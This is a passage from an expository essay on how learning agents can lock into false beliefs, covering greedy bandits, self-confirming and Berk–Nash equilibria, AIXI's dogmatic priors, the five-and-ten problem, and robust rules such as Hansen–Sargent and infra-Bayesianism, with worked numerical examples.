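When the condition holds, the greedy learner's expected total loss, compared with always choosing the best option, grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds. When it fails, there is a hypothesis, which Slivkins and colleagues call a decoy, under which an option that is actually inferior is best and has the same payoff as in reality. A learner that starts with one sample of each option may get unlucky samples that favour the decoy. It then takes the option that is best under the decoy, and the payoffs match the decoy's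 prediction. With positive probability, the learner never takes another option, so its expected loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

The two-route problem has many decoys, including the hypothesis that A succeeds 45% of the time and B 30%. The robot can't rule this out even if it knows A's success rate exactly. But if it also knew that the two rates add up to 115%, it could work out from A's 45% that B succeeds 70% of the time, and it would not need to explore.

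Slivkins and colleagues find that the greedy learner fails in almost all problems of several standard types, including those in which the payoff is a linear function of an option's features and those in which similar options have similar payoffs. It does better when circumstances, such as patients' symptoms, vary from one choice to the next and the payoff depends linearly on them. With enough variety, different options look best at different times, so the learner tries them without being designed to explore.

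"Fails" here means that the learner has some chance, possibly tiny, of getting stuck permanently. Slivkins and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this chance, which shrinks exponentially as the number of options grows or the differences between hypotheses narrow. The theorem shows where greedy learning is unsafe, but not how often it goes wrong. They also show that almost any sensible method succeeds when self-identifiability holds, so the greedy learner's successes are little evidence in its favour.

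### Beliefs that confirm themselves

The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced the term "self-confirming equilibrium" in 1993. They had games in mind, where a player can go on believing something false about how an opponent would answer a move that the player never makes. Battigalli and Lanzani (2016), in *A Note on Self-confirming Equilibrium and Stochastic Control*, define the idea for a single decision maker. An action and a belief form a self-confirming equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

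- The action has the highest expected payoff according to the belief.
- The belief gives probability one to models that agree with the truth about what the agent will observe if it takes this action.

The second condition does not restrict what the agent believes about other actions. The robot on route A meets both conditions.

Battigalli and Lanzani show that if an agent follows its optimal strategy, gives some prior weight to the truth, and never faces a tie between actions, then with probability one its actions and beliefs converge to a self-confirming equilibrium. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that even such an agent will settle on the right action.

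In their example, a safe action always gives a reward of 2, and a risky action gives either 3 or 0. The agent considers two models. Under the pessimistic model, the risky action gives 3 half the time, for an average of 1.5. Under the optimistic model, which is true, it gives 3 five times in six, for an average of 2.5. Each 0 triples the odds in favour of the pessimistic model, and each 3 multiplies them by three fifths. The agent stops taking the risky action once the probability of the pessimistic model passes a threshold. The threshold is higher for a more patient agent, but it is always below one, so a long enough run of early zeros will push the probability past it. From then on the agent takes only the safe action and gets no evidence that would change its beliefs.

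Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, apply the same idea to beliefs about causes. In their model, an agent intervenes on part of the world, observes some of the results and updates its beliefs about what causes what. In a steady state, the agent takes the best action given its beliefs, counting both the immediate payoff and the value of what it might learn, and the action's actual results leave those beliefs unchanged.

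They illustrate this with two stories. In one, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe the sun will not rise otherwise. In the other, the governor of a colonial Indian city pays a bounty for dead cobras. Local people start breeding cobras to collect the money, and some escape. The governor's model does not include breeding. The table gives the cobra population on a scale from 0 to 2.

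| Action | Expected result | Actual result | Does the agent take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perform the ritual | Sun rises | Sun rises | Yes |
| Skip the ritual | No sunrise | Sun rises | No |
| Pay the bounty | Population 0 | Population 2 | Yes |
| Pay no bounty | Population 1 | Population 1 | No |

In each story, one of the two actions would reveal the error. The governor takes this action because his model overrates it. He expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but he gets −5 after offering the bounty. His model can't explain this result, so he adopts one that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty. The tribe underrates skipping the ritual, which would reveal the error. Its members expect a payoff of 9 with the ritual and 0 without it, so they perform the ritual and observe the sunrise they predicted. Patience would not lead them to test their model, because they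 are certain of it and expect to learn nothing from skipping a morning.

A false model doesn't always lead to a steady state. Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent that chooses repeatedly between left and right, each of which succeeds half the time. The agent considers only two models. Under one, right succeeds 75% of the time and left 50%, and under the other it is the reverse. If the agent keeps choosing right, it succeeds half the time, which is evidence for the model that favours left. It then switches to left, where the same thing happens in reverse. The agent alternates like this forever, testing both actions repeatedly, but never discovers that they are equally good.

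These agents never consider that all their models might be wrong. Halpern and colleagues therefore add an agent that suspects its own ignorance. It cannot list the models it is missing, because if it could, it would simply include them. But it can estimate the probability *p* that an action will produce something none of its models can explain, and guess how much such a discovery would be worth. It values an action at

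p × D + (1 − p) × M

where *D* is the value of the discovery and *M* is the value of the action according to its existing models.

Suppose the members of the tribe reason this way, and value each day at 90% of the day before. Performing the ritual forever is then worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90 to them. If they skip one morning, find that the ritual was needed, and perform it from then on, they get 0.9 × 90 = 81. If they think a discovery would be worth 100, and give skipping a probability *p* of leading to one, they will skip a morning only if 100*p* + 81(1 − *p*) is more than 90. This requires *p* to be above 9/19, or about 47%. People who have seen their model succeed every day of their lives are unlikely to be so doubtful. Halpern and colleagues note that the possibility of discovery affects the agent's choice only when its known options have low value. This kind of doubt is therefore more useful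 to a system that is already doing poorly than to one that is doing well with a false belief.

### AIXI and the dogmatic prior

The tribe is certain of something false. An agent that gives some probability to every hypothesis and reasons perfectly from there could still end up like the tribe. AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, reasons this way.

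At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It starts with a universal prior, which gives a positive weight w(ν) to every environment *ν* in a class that includes all computable ones. Its prediction, called ξ, is the weighted sum of the predictions that these environments make:

ξ(observations | actions) = Σ w(ν) × ν(observations | actions)

AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected value under ξ, where value is a weighted average of all future rewards. It extends Solomonoff's universal predictor to an agent that acts, but no computer can run AIXI exactly.

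Solomonoff's predictor tolerates a bad choice of prior, because switching from one universal prior to another changes the number of mistakes only by a fixed amount. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI has no similar guarantee. Let *π* be any rule for choosing actions that a program can compute, such as "always do nothing", and let *ε* be any positive number. Then there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow *π* for as long as the expected value of following it, according to the original ξ, is above *ε*.

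The proof constructs an environment *H*, for "hell". As long as the agent follows *π*, *H* produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ. Once the agent deviates from *π*, *H* gives a reward of 0 forever.

Next, combine *H* with the original mixture:

ξ′ = ½H + (ε/2)ξ

Every environment that had a positive weight in ξ still has one in ξ′, so the new prior is also universal.

Now suppose that AIXI has obeyed *π* so far and has observed some history *h*. Because *H* copies ξ while the agent obeys, H(h) = ξ(h). By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of *H* is

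½H(h) / (½H(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = ½ / (½ + ε/2) = 1/(1 + ε)

The probability of the history cancels out, so the weight of *H* stays the same no matter what AIXI observes or for how long. The remaining weight, ε/(1 + ε), belongs to ξ.

It remains to compare AIXI's options. If it obeys, *H* and ξ agree about what will follow, and the expected value is more than *ε* by assumption. If it disobeys, *H* gives it 0 and ξ gives it at most 1, so the expected value is at most

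(1/(1 + ε)) × 0 + (ε/(1 + ε)) × 1 = ε/(1 + ε)

This is less than *ε*, so AIXI obeys. Obeying leaves the weight of *H* unchanged, so the same argument applies at the next step.

With ε = 0.05, the weight of *H* is about 95.2%, and AIXI expects at most 0.048 from disobedience. It will therefore follow the rule as long as it expects to earn more than 5% of the maximum reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a simple task in which the agent earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. AIXI can have a prior that makes it follow a rule that gets only every third digit right, which earns a third of the maximum reward, whereas guessing at random would earn half.

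AIXI keeps believing in hell because it never does the one thing that would distinguish *H* from ξ, so *H* retains its weight. The belief does not come from a failure to learn. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. Unlike the tribe, AIXI also never rules out the truth.

### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency*, an essay series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a similar failure in an agent that reasons by logical proof. The agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and knows that it will receive whichever bill it takes. Before acting, it spends a long time searching for proofs about what would follow each choice. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10, it takes the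 $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

If the agent searches for long enough, it takes the $5, even though nothing seems likely to go wrong. The explanation starts with the statement *P*, "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

Suppose *P* has a proof. The agent will find the proof and take the $5. The first half of *P* is then true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So if *P* has a proof, *P* is true. The agent can carry out this reasoning itself.

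According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a formal system that can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*. So *P* has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The robot that gives up on route B has a false belief about B, which one more trip might start to correct. The agent in the five-and-ten problem, by contrast, has made no logical mistake. Its low valuation of the $10 is true only because it never takes the $10, and further reasoning will not change that valuation. *Embedded Agency* calls the agent's proof spurious, and uses the same word for any reasoning that marks an untaken action as bad and so removes the feedback that might have corrected that judgment.

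The example depends partly on how the agent searches. If it looks for short proofs first and accepts any proof about its options, it quickly proves that taking the $10 leads to $10, and takes it. But this can fail in a world that is harder to predict, where the spurious proof can be the shortest. Some uncertainty about its own behaviour may not prevent the error either. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that always takes the left path and believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Because damaged circuits would cause many other problems, the agent expects disaster if it goes right, so it keeps going left.

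One remedy is to make the agent take each action with some small probability, at moments it cannot predict. If it faces similar choices often enough, it will learn from experience what the $10 bill is worth. This remedy also has a limit, because an action may have different consequences as a rare surprise than as a regular habit. A security guard who steals once, unpredictably, may get away with it, but an employer who can recognise that a guard has a policy of stealing will not hire him.

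### Are these priors too contrived to matter?

It is difficult to state a rule that excludes bad priors, even those nobody would deliberately build into an agent, such as a belief in hell. Leike acknowledges that the prior in the proof is unnatural, and hopes that such examples will help people find better priors. A universal prior favours environments with short programs, so it depends on the choice of programming language. One might require this language to be close to some ordinary reference language, meaning that a short program can translate between them. Leike calculates that translating programs from the reference language into the dogmatic one takes about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is five bits when ε = 0.05. Translating in the other direction takes roughly as many bits as describing the reference language, the rule *π* and the number *ε*. Requiring closeness would therefore exclude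 elaborate dogmas but could admit simple ones like "always do nothing". It would also leave the problem of choosing the reference language.

Much simpler priors can have the same effect. In an example from *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026), an agent chooses repeatedly between A and B. It assigns 90% probability to one hypothesis, under which A always pays 1/2 and B pays nothing, and spreads the other 10% over a wide range of alternatives. If A does always pay 1/2, each payment makes this hypothesis more probable, because A's payoff varies under most of the alternatives. After ten payments its probability is about 99.8%, so the agent has become more confident that B is worthless by observing only A. Every optimal policy for this agent chooses A forever, even though the agent never entirely rules out that B is better.

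The two-route example works even without a pessimistic prior. Before trying B, the robot thinks B is probably better than A, but one failure is enough to make it avoid B.

Laurent Orseau proved a more general result, which Leike presents. Whatever prior a Bayesian agent starts with, there is a computable environment in which, from some point on, it gets half the reward it could. The proof starts with an environment that has a safe action, which always gives a reward of 1/2, and an exploratory one, which leads to a stretch of zero rewards so long that it covers almost all of the future the agent takes into account.

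Suppose that the agent explores infinitely often in this environment. Whenever it explores at a late stage, the true value of its behaviour is close to zero. A Bayesian agent learns to predict that value, so its expectations must also approach zero. But the agent has never ruled out the true environment, which still has at least its prior weight *w*, and where always taking the safe action would earn 1/2. Its best available plan must therefore have an expected value of at least w/2, which is a contradiction. So the agent explores only finitely often. Another environment could be identical until the agent's last exploration, but with exploring after that point leading to the maximum reward. The agent would never discover this and would keep receiving 1/2.

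This answers the objection that only contrived priors cause trouble, but it relies on a contrived environment, one that changes just after a particular agent has stopped exploring. Orseau's theorem does not show that such environments are common. Leike also describes a class of environments in which Bayesian agents do learn to act optimally, where the agent can always get back to any state, the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the agent plans further ahead as time passes. The case for testing in everyday problems therefore rests more on examples like the two routes, and on the finding of Slivkins and colleagues that decoys occur in most standard problems, than on AIXI.

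To learn to act optimally in every computable environment, an agent must explore infinitely often. Each exploration must last as long as the stretch of future the agent cares about, because some rewards appear only after many consecutive steps in an unpromising direction. Thompson sampling is one way to do this. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its posterior probability, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. After one failure on route B, the delivery robot would assign a probability of 0.55², or about 30%, to B being better than A, so it would take B on the next trip with that probability. Since this probability never falls to zero, the robot would keep returning to B until it had learned B's true rate.

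Leike gives an example in which Thompson sampling loses a lot of reward. An agent knows that one option gives a reward of 0.99, and that exactly one of a hundred others gives 1 while the rest give nothing. Thompson sampling tries about fifty of the hundred on average before it finds the right one. That option gives only 0.01 more per round than the known one, so the agent then needs about 5,000 rounds to make up the lost reward. A Bayesian agent that does not care much about the distant future would take the 0.99 every time, and most people would think that choice wise.

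The disagreement is partly about what counts as a mistake. A Bayesian agent stops testing when, by its own probabilities, it expects to lose more from further tests than it would gain. Anyone who trusts those probabilities has no reason to object. People who hold that a system must test actions its model predicts will go badly reply that the probabilities themselves need testing, so the agent can't rely on them to decide when to stop. This reply is strongest when tests risk little and the system will use the results for a long time. It is weaker when a test might be fatal, since an agent that tries every action will also try the ones it can't recover from.

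The guarantee for Thompson sampling also assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. An agent that keeps switching between left and right, as in the example from Halpern and colleagues, tries both actions infinitely often but never learns that they are equally good.

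## The view that the model itself must stay open to doubt

On this view, neither relying on a model nor testing it is enough, because the system interprets the results using the hypotheses it already has. If none of these is true, more evidence only helps the system find the false hypothesis that fits best. The system should therefore act as though its whole model might be wrong, including in ways it cannot describe.

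*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) gives two good reasons to expect a model to be misspecified. People have biases they don't notice, such as overconfidence, and they deliberately simplify a world that is too complex to represent. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa) adds a third that applies to any AI system. The world contains the system itself and perhaps others that are more complex, so no hypothesis simple enough for the system to compute can describe the world exactly.

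### Where belief settles when every hypothesis is false

Statisticians measure how badly a hypothesis fits with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *p* gives the true probability of each possible result *x*, and *q* gives the probability according to the hypothesis, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

The divergence is zero if the hypothesis is exactly right and positive otherwise. Bayes' rule raises the odds of whichever hypothesis gave a higher probability to what happened, so over many results the odds between two hypotheses shift at an exponential rate towards the one with the smaller divergence.

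In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved that if all of a reasoner's hypotheses are false, the posterior concentrates on those with the smallest divergence from the truth, provided that the observations are independent and come from a fixed source and that some technical conditions hold. Esponda and Pouzo illustrate this with a fair coin and a reasoner who considers only four biases. The table shows what happens if the reasoner starts with equal probabilities and sees 50 heads in 100 tosses.

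| Probability of heads under the hypothesis | Divergence from a fair coin | Posterior after 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.144 | 0.0004% |
| 0.30 | 0.087 | 0.13% |
| 0.60 | 0.020 | 99.87% |
| 0.90 | 0.511 | practically 0 |

The reasoner is now almost certain that the coin comes up heads 60% of the time, though half the tosses were tails. Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with one another, so it can't reject all four.

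The hypothesis with the smallest divergence isn't always the numerically closest one. Suppose a coin comes up heads 90% of the time, and the candidates are 82% and 97%. The 97% hypothesis is closer, but it gives tails a probability of only 3%, so each tail counts heavily against it. Its divergence is 0.053, compared with 0.025 for the 82% hypothesis, so belief settles on 82%.

If two hypotheses fit equally well, a reasoner's belief may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only candidates for its chance of heads are 0.25 and 0.75. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.75 by three, and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend only on the difference between the number of heads and tails. If the tosses continue long enough, heads will at some point lead by any given number, and so will tails. The reasoner therefore keeps switching between near certainty in one hypothesis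 and near certainty in the other. Starting from even odds, there is a 76% chance that after 100 tosses the reasoner is more than 98% sure of one of them.

A good fit also doesn't guarantee good decisions. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) describes an agent that can bet 1 on heads, bet 1 on tails, or stay out. The coin comes up heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two possibilities, 90% and 40%. The 40% model fits better, so the agent ends up betting on tails. It expects to gain 0.2 per round but loses 0.2 on average, while staying out would have lost nothing.

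### When the best fit depends on the action

The agent's bets do not affect the coin, so the same hypothesis fits best whatever the agent does. In other cases, a false model may fit the results of one action well and those of another badly. The best-fitting model then depends on the agent's actions, which depend on the model it believes.

Esponda and Pouzo introduced the term "Berk–Nash equilibrium" in 2016 for a point where these two influences balance. As in a self-confirming equilibrium, the action must have the highest expected payoff according to the agent's belief. But the belief only has to be limited to the models in the agent's set that have the smallest divergence from the truth about that action's results, so it may predict those results incorrectly.

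If a Bayesian agent's actions settle, they settle on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. This result covers agents that consider only the next payoff. It also covers a far-sighted agent if the best-fitting models all agree about the results of the actions it takes, because it then expects to learn nothing more and has no reason to experiment.

### A worker who overrates her ability

One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is a special case of a model from Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*. A worker chooses her effort *a*, and her average output is

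(ability + a) × return

Random noise raises or lowers her output each time. Her payoff is her output minus a²/2, where *a* is her effort. Suppose that her ability and the return to effort are both 1. As she increases her effort, her output then rises at a rate of 1 and a²/2 rises at a rate of *a*, so her best effort is 1. At that effort, her output averages 2 and her payoff averages 1.5.

The worker is certain that her ability is 2 and tries to learn the return from her output. Suppose she starts with the correct estimate of 1, and so chooses the best effort. She expects an average output of 3 but gets 2. Since she doesn't question her ability, she concludes that the return is only 2/3, because (2 + 1) × 2/3 = 2. Effort now seems less worthwhile, so she reduces hers to 2/3, and her output falls.

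The table assumes that she keeps each level of effort long enough to learn her average output, then re-estimates the return using only that output. If she instead did Bayesian updating on her whole record, she would reach the same limit more slowly.

| Stage | Effort | Predicted output | Actual output | New estimate of return | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 2.000 | 0.667 | 1.500 |
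| 2 | 0.667 | 1.778 | 1.667 | 0.625 | 1.444 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 1.641 | 1.625 | 0.619 | 1.430 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 1.621 | 1.619 | 0.618 | 1.427 |
| Limit | 0.618 | 1.618 | 1.618 | 0.618 | 1.427 |

Her estimate of the return is (1 + a)/(2 + a), and she sets her effort equal to this estimate. So a(2 + a) = 1 + a, or a² + a − 1 = 0, and the limit is the positive solution, about 0.618.

At each stage the worker's predictions improve and her payoff falls. In the end her average residual is zero, so nothing looks wrong. Heidhues and colleagues show that in their model the remaining errors look like ordinary noise, however much data the agent collects. They call such learning self-defeating, because being able to adjust makes the agent worse off. If the worker could not have changed her effort, she would still have underestimated the return, at 0.667, but kept her payoff of 1.5.

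Deliberate testing would not help her much. If she returned to an effort of 1, she would produce 2 on average, whereas her model now predicts 1.854. But she is willing to revise only her estimate of the return. If she spent half her time at an effort of 1 and the other half at whatever effort she thought best, that estimate would settle at about 0.647, still far below the true value. To make proper use of the test, she would have to question her belief about her own ability.

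Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-making Under Model Misspecification*, find that Thompson sampling, which never stops exploring, has a similar weakness. They study an agent with a misspecified set of models that chooses between two options with normally distributed payoffs. Depending on the details, the agent's beliefs may concentrate on a correct or an incorrect model, or keep shifting between models.

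### How much harm a false model does

The worker loses only about 5% of her best payoff, but the loss can be much larger. Heidhues and colleagues consider a decision-maker whose output is her ability plus outside conditions, minus a loss if her decision doesn't match those conditions. In a simplified version, suppose the loss is 0.9 times the mismatch, and she overrates her ability by 1. Let *d* be the amount by which she underestimates the conditions. Relative to the best possible output, she expects 1 − *d* and gets −0.9*d*. Her beliefs stop changing when the output she expects equals the output she gets, which happens at *d* = 10. She then loses 9 units of output because she overrated her ability by one unit.

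If the loss were only half the mismatch, she would underestimate the conditions by 2 and lose 1 unit. She therefore ends up further from the truth when mistakes reduce her output more, because each mistake makes the conditions look worse. Underconfidence does less harm. If she underrated her ability by 1, with a loss of 0.9 times the mismatch, she would be pleasantly surprised at first and overestimate the conditions. Her decisions would then lower her output, which would partly correct the overestimate. She would end up overestimating the conditions by about 0.53 and losing about 0.47 units.

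In other cases a false belief does no harm in the long run. If a team's output depends on effort and on the team's total ability, a member who overrates herself will underrate her colleagues by the same amount. Her estimate of the total is still correct, so she chooses the right effort.

These examples assume that the agent never lowers her opinion of herself. Heidhues and colleagues defend this assumption with psychological evidence that people are very reluctant to do so. They also show that an agent who starts out uncertain about her ability, but overrates her own contributions, ends up with the same false belief about outside conditions.

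A small error can matter if the agent's actions magnify it. Esponda and Pouzo describe a result by Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii about someone learning about her own ability. Her chance of success is her ability times her effort, plus a base rate. Suppose her ability is 0.2, but she thinks it may be 0.4, and she believes the base rate is 29% when it is 30%. At an effort of 1, she succeeds 50% of the time. She would expect 49% if her ability were 0.2 and 69% if it were 0.4, so the evidence favours the true value, 0.2.

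As she becomes more certain, she has less to learn from trying hard, and in the model her effort falls towards zero. At an effort of 0.05 she succeeds 31% of the time. The low-ability hypothesis now predicts 30% and the high-ability hypothesis exactly 31%, so the evidence favours the high-ability hypothesis, which is false. Her belief can settle on an ability of 0.4 but not on 0.2. With more than two possible values, it converges to the highest, whatever her real ability.

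### A monopolist who never settles on a price

Some agents with false models never settle on an action, like the one that kept switching between left and right. Esponda and Pouzo discuss Yaw Nyarko's 1991 example of a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so average revenue is 68 or 20. The monopolist believes that average sales are α − β × price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The true values would be α = 42 and β = 4, which he considers impossible.

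If he charges 2 for a long time, the best-fitting model has α = 40 and β = 3. It predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for revenue of 100, so he raises the price. If he then charges 10 for a long time, he sells only 2 units. The models that fit this predict sales between 26.8 and 30 at the low price, for revenue of at least 53.6, so he lowers the price again.

He keeps switching between the two prices forever, but the share of time he spends at each one converges. In the long run he charges 10 once in every 36 periods. The best-fitting model then has α = 40 and β = 10/3, and predicts a revenue of 66.7 at either price. His actual average revenue is also 66.7, only 2% less than he would earn by always charging 2.

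Unlike the worker, the monopolist keeps being surprised. When he charges 10, he sells about 2 units on average, but his long-run best model predicts 6.7. Acting repeatedly exposes his error, as the first view suggests it would, but he can't correct it without considering values of α and β he has ruled out.

### Choosing actions that do tolerably under nearby models

A system can't simply add a hypothesis it has never thought of. Economists and AI researchers have therefore proposed that it prefer actions that turn out tolerably under every model in some set, even if another action is better under the model it favours.

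The simplest version is the max–min rule, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Given a set *C* of models, the system chooses the action *a* that maximises

min over p in C of E_p[payoff of a]

where E_p is the expected payoff if *p* is true. For Lanzani's bet, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| Action | If heads are 40% | If heads are 90% | Worst of the two | In reality (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
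| Bet on heads | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bet on tails | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that follows the max–min rule stays out. This avoids the Bayesian agent's loss, though betting on heads would have been better. But the rule only protects the agent against uncertainty about which of its models is true. If the agent discards the 90% hypothesis after enough tosses, one model remains, and the agent bets on tails.

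In 2001 the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a rule for an agent that has a single model *q* but doesn't fully trust it. The agent imagines an opponent who can replace *q* with any other model *p*, but must pay a penalty that grows with the divergence between them. The value of an action is

V(a) = min over p of { E_p[payoff of a] + λ D(p‖q) }

The number λ sets how high the penalty is. A low λ means that the opponent can move far from *q* cheaply, so the agent is more fearful. The minimum also has a simpler form, which uses only *q*:

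V(a) = −λ ln E_q[ e^(−payoff/λ) ]

Suppose the agent's model assigns heads a probability of 40%, and the agent is considering a bet on tails. If λ = 10, the bet is worth about 0.15, so the agent takes it. If λ = 1, the bet is worth about −0.27, so the agent declines it. The bet is worth zero when λ is about 2.47. At that point, the opponent's best choice is to make heads 60% likely, which is also the true probability. The bet then has an expected payoff of −0.2, which the penalty of 2.47 × 0.081 = 0.2 cancels.

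Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, extend this to an agent with a set *Q* of models, none of which it fully trusts:

V(a) = min over p of { E_p[payoff of a] + λ × min over q in Q of D(p‖q) }

The penalty now depends on the distance from *p* to the nearest model in *Q*. When *Q* contains only one model, this is Hansen and Sargent's rule. As λ becomes infinite, the opponent can choose only models in *Q*, and the rule becomes max–min. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues describe the extra models as a "protective belt" around the ones the agent has reasons for. They derive the rule from axioms about rational preference. Under one of these axioms, which they call caution, the agent takes a sure option over an uncertain one unless its models justify choosing the uncertain one.

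They also give less extreme versions that drop this axiom. In one, the agent calculates Hansen and Sargent's value for each model in *Q* separately, then averages the values using its prior. Here the prior is the probability that each model is the best available approximation, because an agent that thinks all its models are false can't give each one a probability of being true.

### Letting the evidence decide how much to doubt

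A fixed λ can make the agent miss profitable bets. If the coin does come up heads 40% of the time, the agent's model is exactly right, and betting on tails would earn 0.2 per round. But with λ = 1 the agent never bets, however well its model predicts.

Lanzani therefore lets the agent's concern depend on its record. The agent compares the probability that its best model assigned to everything observed with the highest probability that any model in a much wider class would have assigned. It takes the logarithm of the ratio and divides by the number of observations. This average measures how much the agent's models fail to explain. The agent then sets λ equal to a constant *c* divided by the average, so a worse fit lowers λ and makes the agent more cautious.

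In the betting example, heads come up 60% of the time and the best model gives heads a probability of 40%, so the average approaches 0.081. If *c* is 0.1, λ approaches about 1.2 and the agent doesn't bet. If heads instead come up 40% of the time, the average approaches zero, λ grows without limit, and the agent bets on tails.

Lanzani proves that for a suitable *c*, such an agent does almost as well in the long run as the best result it could guarantee itself whatever happened, and almost as well as the best action if one of its models is nearly correct. An ordinary Bayesian can fail to achieve the first result, and an agent that always uses the max–min rule can fail to achieve the second.

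The agent's long-run behavior depends on how strongly it reacts when its models fit the evidence poorly. If it underreacts, any action it settles on is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as it would be for an agent with no doubts about its models. If it overreacts and its models are wrong, it eventually follows a max–min rule. An agent between these extremes may never settle on one action. Lanzani gives the example of a central bank whose models omit that an aggressive policy makes inflation more volatile. The models explain the results of a cautious policy well, so the bank becomes more confident in them and adopts the aggressive policy. The models then predict poorly, and the bank returns to the cautious policy.

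The proof requires that the same model fits best whatever the agent does, and that the results of one action reveal the results of the others. The proof therefore doesn't cover the delivery robot's choice between two routes, and an agent that doubts its model still needs to test it.

### Infra-Bayesianism and partial hypotheses

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel (who writes as Diffractor) developed infra-Bayesianism, which changes what counts as a hypothesis. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability to every possible sequence of observations, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe one feature of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy and Appel give the example "every other bit is a 0", which specifies half of the bits in a sequence and leaves the others open. This hypothesis corresponds to the set of all probability distributions with this feature. It can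 be true even if the agent could never describe the whole sequence.

For each such set, the agent judges a policy by how well it would do if an opponent called Murphy picked the worst member. If the true world is in the set, the policy will do at least this well on average. The agent can also have a prior over several partial hypotheses and update it as evidence comes in.

Updating is harder than in ordinary Bayesian reasoning. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails". It does not know which of two worlds it is in, Copy or Reverse Heads, and has no probabilities for them. In Copy, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, if the coin shows tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin shows heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

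| Plan | Expected reward in Copy | Expected reward in Reverse Heads | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the best plan by this rule is to always say "tails". Suppose the coin shows heads. If the agent considers only what can happen next, each answer earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other, so the worst case is 0 either way and the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

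The agent solves this by remembering what its plan would have earned if the coin had shown tails. Weighted by the probability of tails, this is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. The agent adds these amounts to the possible rewards for each answer, also weighted by one half. This gives the same totals as in the table, so the agent says "tails" as it planned. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore stores both a set of probability distributions and the value it would have received in circumstances that did not occur.

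Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes how the theory applies to an agent that uses a deliberately coarse description of its surroundings. The agent groups many detailed states into one and leaves open what happens inside each group, but it can still have a guarantee about its performance in the detailed world. This directly answers the problem that a system can't represent the whole world, although the guarantee is only as good as the worst case the coarse description allows.

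### Is robust choice too cautious?

Critics object that the worst case is a poor guide to action. Anyone might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but people don't plan every action around that possibility. If the set of models includes one in which every action earns nothing, the max–min rule can't rank the actions, because their worst cases are all equal.

Infra-Bayesians reply that the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis, then weights the hypotheses by their probabilities. A hypothesis under which the agent's choice makes no difference adds the same amount to every action's value, so it doesn't affect the decision. Another hypothesis might be that strokes are rare, with everything else left open. An agent that learned it would stop planning for an immediate stroke. Lanzani's rule addresses the objection differently, by reducing the agent's caution as long as its models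 predict well.

Neither reply shows that caution corrects the agent's actual mistake. Lanzani describes a taxpayer who believes that every extra pound will be taxed at his average rate, when the rate rises with income, so he works more than is best for him. Doubt about his model makes him work less, because he wants to risk less on a tax system he doesn't understand, and this happens to help. Lanzani's other example is a buyer who doesn't realise that higher offers attract sellers with better goods. He offers too little, and doubt makes him offer even less, because an offer of zero has a certain result. If he leaves the market, he also stops receiving evidence about the goods.

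Hansen and Sargent's rule also fails to help the overconfident worker. When noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the rule lowers the value of every level of effort by the same amount, 1/(2λ), so her choice stays the same. Lanzani's rule doesn't help either, because her model fits perfectly at an effort of 0.618 and her concern that it is wrong disappears.

Suppose she now considers every ability from 1 to 2, each with the return that would explain her present output. The worst case for working harder is a return of 0.618, which would waste the extra effort, and the worst case for working less is a return of 1, which would lose her too much output. The max–min rule therefore keeps her effort where it is. Her hypotheses now include the truth, but she would have to try a different level of effort to find it, and the rule keeps her from doing so.

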